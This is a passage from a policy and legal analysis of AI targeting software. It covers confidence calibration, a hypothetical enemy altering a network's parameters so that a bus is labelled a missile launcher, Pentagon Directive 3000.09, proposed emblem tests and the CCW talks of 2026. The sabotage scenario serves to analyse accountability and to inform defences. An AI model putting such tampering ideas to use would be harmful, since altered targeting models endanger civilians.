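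It is tempting to read 80% confidence as 20% doubt, but the number depends on where the developers calibrated the model. Suppose that half of the long vehicles in their test were launchers, and that 80% of those with a score of 0.8 really were launchers, odds of 4 to 1. On a road where one long vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If the vehicles look the same as in the test, the odds for a vehicle with that score become

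$$4 \times \frac{1}{99} \approx 0.04$$

which is a probability of about 4%.

A designer can also raise the confidence score without improving the model. Suppose the model considers only two labels. A share of 0.8 then means that "missile launcher" leads "bus" by about 1.39 points of raw score. Doubling all the parameters in the last layer doubles every raw score, and therefore the lead, which the softmax function converts to a share of 0.94. No image's label changes. A treaty that allowed attacks above 90% confidence would then permit this strike, even though the doubling added no information about the bus.

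Correctly identifying a vehicle does not fully settle whether attacking it is lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army temporarily uses the bus to transport military personnel, but the bus returns to purely civilian use before the strike and may look the same as it did during its military use.

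A score can still be useful evidence. If tests on local traffic had shown that 95% of the vehicles with this score were launchers, a commander would have good reason to give the score weight. But that 95% would be a measured precision, and the commander would still have to carry out any other feasible check.

States disagree about the presumption. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains one. A July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The revision is closer to the Protocol, but it doesn't specify how strong the information must be. When it ratified the Protocol, Britain said that the presumption for people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override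 the commander's duty to protect the troops. These differences matter most when the evidence is weak or evenly balanced, as it may be when the commander has only a label and a score.

### Responsibility if an enemy altered the parameters

Now suppose that an enemy had secretly raised the constant that the network adds to its "missile launcher" score, and that the network would have labelled the bus correctly without this change.

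The state that fired is still responsible for the strike despite the sabotage, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes it responsible for what its forces do. Whether the strike broke the law is a separate question, because the duty to verify targets requires only feasible care. An army that had skipped the signature check on the model file, or ignored a sudden rise in alerts, would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible. One that had taken every reasonable precaution might have broken no rule, even though the strike killed the passengers.

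A state could also plead force majeure, a defence in the general law of state responsibility for unforeseen events beyond its control. The event must make compliance materially impossible, and the defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk. The defence would be weak wherever an analyst could have rechecked the image.

Crootof describes a gap in accountability that already exists for ordinary accidents. Individuals are criminally liable only if they acted wilfully, and states are responsible only if they committed a wrongful act. US military contractors also have protection from product liability, so the supplier of a faulty model may not have to pay. She considers the legal standards appropriate but wants separate mechanisms to compensate civilians. Victims of a sabotaged model would benefit if payment didn't depend on proving who had altered the file,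 which could take years or be impossible.

A saboteur's legal position depends on why they altered the model. Article 37 allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys, and altering a model so that it misses tanks looks like a modern ruse. Altering it so that an enemy weapon hits a bus full of civilians would be a deliberate attack on civilians, which is a war crime. No court is known to have decided such a case, and a prosecutor would have to prove who altered the model and that they intended to hit civilians. The law is less clear about a saboteur who only wants to make the system unreliable but knows that more civilian trucks will be hit. The duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations would probably apply, but applying it to sabotaged software would be new.

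The owner can no longer claim ignorance once it discovers the change. Any further attack that relied on the same model without an independent check would be hard to reconcile with Article 57.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, written after the strike on the school at Minab, treats it as still in force. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive its senior-level reviews when there is an urgent military need.

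The 2023 version requires developers to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, against an adversary that adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for further human input. After the initial operational tests, changes to the system require further testing, including a check that new software hasn't broken something that worked before. If the system's behaviour changes because it has kept learning, it must be tested again.

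The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target. If a weapon sent to find launchers hits a bus, that is an unintended engagement. The directive requires designers to reduce the likelihood and the consequences of failures that could lead to this. The possible causes it lists include enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing and decoys, which cover most of the ways an attacker could alter parameters or deceive the camera.

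The directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity against interference by unauthorised parties, in proportion to the possible consequences, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A programme office might comply by signing the model file and still never compare the copy in memory with it, so bit flips in that copy would go unnoticed.

The directive covers only weapons, so it excludes decision-support software such as Maven. The strictest American testing rules therefore don't directly apply to the software with the longest record of use in strikes.

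### Testing for the red cross

A Just Security article proposes a more specific test. According to the article, the Pentagon does not require targeting software to recognise humanitarian workers and has no standard for measuring whether it does. Under the proposal, testers would show the software scenes containing protected emblems (the red cross, red crescent and red crystal), and the software would fail if it recommended a strike. Before using a system, regional commanders would also have to certify that its tests had taken account of local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

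Errors are to be expected because, as the article points out, aid workers can resemble soldiers in surveillance data. They often travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and talk to armed groups to agree safe routes. They may also carry their organisation's logo instead of an emblem that the Geneva Conventions protect. An Israeli strike in April 2024 hit a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen.

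A pass/fail test is easy to run, but it needs many scenes to reveal rare failures. A system that fails on 1% of scenes would pass ten in a row about 90% of the time, but 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The scenes would also need realistic distances. When each pixel represents 25 centimetres, a red cross one metre wide covers only four by four pixels, and mud or shadow could easily hide it.

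The article accepts that armed groups may paint emblems on their own vehicles, but points out that the law already forbids such misuse. A system that never recommended marked vehicles as targets would reward groups that do this. It could instead refer marked vehicles to an analyst, which adds little burden when the system only supports human decisions.

The authors argue that the lack of such tests falls short of the duty to take feasible precautions. This goes beyond the text of Article 57, which regulates attacks and doesn't mention software tests. But there is a strong case for counting a test as a feasible precaution if it needs few resources and could prevent attacks on ambulances. The test would not protect the bus, because the bus carries no emblem.

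### The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had promised more than software testing. According to Crootof, its August 2022 action plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk, and the Pentagon later hired about 166 people for the work. She writes that under Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the institutions.

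The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence may not have closed completely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes an unnamed official saying that the administration wanted to shut the centre but needed Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Military Times reported a later cut of about 90% of the centre's staff, which would leave an office that formally exists but can review very little.

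The magazine also describes Palantir software that could do some of this work. It searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, using the military's global No Strike List and any other data the customer selects. The list can be out of date, so the company suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. Such a search might have found a school that was missing from the targeting database, but a moving bus isn't on any list. To find one, the software relies on AI detections of civilians, which users can confirm or reject but which can have the same faults as any other AI detections.

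Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who directed air operations over Afghanistan, welcomes such tools but doubts they would apply in a war with China, which would involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He also says restrictions have drawbacks, and recalls that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. His example is bunkers deep underground, and his argument is weaker for commanders who ride through a city.

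Witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiment with radiologists supports this concern, since even the most experienced ones accepted many wrong suggestions. Just Security calls on Congress to make the Pentagon disclose which targeting algorithms it used in any incident that harmed civilians, including software that only supported a decision. Under such a rule, the Pentagon would have had to answer the question that Central Command could not answer about al-Rawi's death in Iraq.

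### The text that states agreed in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. On 4 September 2026, it adopted a report with an agreed set of elements for a future instrument.

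The elements begin by describing what they cover. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the chair explained on the day of the adoption that the test is what a system can do, not its designers' purpose. A weapon that selects among objects in a category counts as autonomous even if people chose the category. A drone sent to attack any missile launcher it finds would be covered, as would one sent to attack propane tanks. The chair distinguished these cases from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attack's planners had identified themselves.

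The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also test the weapons, including with realistic simulations, and try to reduce automation bias and bias in datasets. According to the ICRC, a later draft, from July 2026, called for tests in realistic and variable environments and for identification functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable".

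Under one clause in the December draft, a system must not be able to change its "mission parameters" significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. The clause covers changes that the system itself makes to the limits of a mission, such as its area or types of target, so it would not apply to an enemy who changed a network's weights.

The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Earlier versions had contained such a limit, but the July draft did not. The limit would prohibit attacks on propane tanks and on buses suspected of carrying soldiers. It would not protect a bus that the software mistakes for a missile launcher, because missile launchers would still be permitted targets.

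In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the week after the negotiations, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The adopted report may therefore lack some provisions of the July draft. Turkey agreed on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, didn't require constant human control, and didn't oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Without that code or data, outsiders would find it very difficult to verify a model's error rate or integrity.

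### The review conference of November 2026

States met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on this basis. The positions below come mainly from the United Nations transcripts and The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026):

| State or group | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Existing law provides a framework; five more years of talks, towards a non-binding agreement |
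| Russia | Existing law is sufficient; each state should decide how people control the weapons |
| Israel | Against binding rules |
| Turkey | The September text should not become the basis for a binding instrument |
| China | A new mandate that every state can accept |
| United Kingdom, Germany, France | Negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it will be binding |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiations on rules to limit the weapons |

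Reports differ on France and Germany. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), from the American public radio station WGCU, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Ukraine, which says it has tested its own fully autonomous system, supported, or was at least willing to accept, a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

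Russia argued before the conference that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. More accurate recognition could spare some civilian vehicles. But Russia's argument needs measured error rates to support it, and Russia has not even acknowledged the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will have two years to develop an instrument and will make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

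About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They disagree partly because they compare the mandate with different things. It gives the experts more than they had before, but the consensus rule that weakened it will still apply in 2028.

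Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. In October 2026, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined. WGCU points out that the United States never ratified the landmine convention but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, so a treaty can influence a state that stays outside it.

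### Error rates and unaltered parameters

The rules deal with the two technical questions as follows:

| Rule | False-positive rate for civilian objects | Check that parameters are unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, Articles 48, 52 and 57 | No figure; attackers must verify targets as far as feasible | Not mentioned, though ignoring signs of tampering could breach Article 57 |
| Protocol, Article 36 | No figure or method | Not mentioned |
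| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic tests, but no figure | Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, but no specific check |
| CCW draft of December 2025 | Testing, but no figure | Not mentioned |

The adopted CCW report could differ from the draft, but states are unlikely to have added a numerical limit, since they were removing paragraphs in the final week. Classified American test plans may contain figures that are not in the directive.

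A single treaty limit on how often a system may mistake civilian vehicles for weapons could be inadequate, because the safe error rate depends on what share of the vehicles in an area are civilian, and a state could meet any limit by testing on easy images. A rule could instead require each army to measure the error rate on vehicles from the place where it intends to use the weapon, and to set the limit according to how many civilian vehicles are there.

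In the district described in the first section, 90% precision required a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this requirement, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 civilian vehicles, chosen at random from local traffic, without it labelling any of them as military. If the model mistook one bus for a missile launcher, they would need about 4,700 vehicles to support the same claim. They could then record a hash of the tested model so that the crew could confirm before launch that the weapon carried the same parameters.
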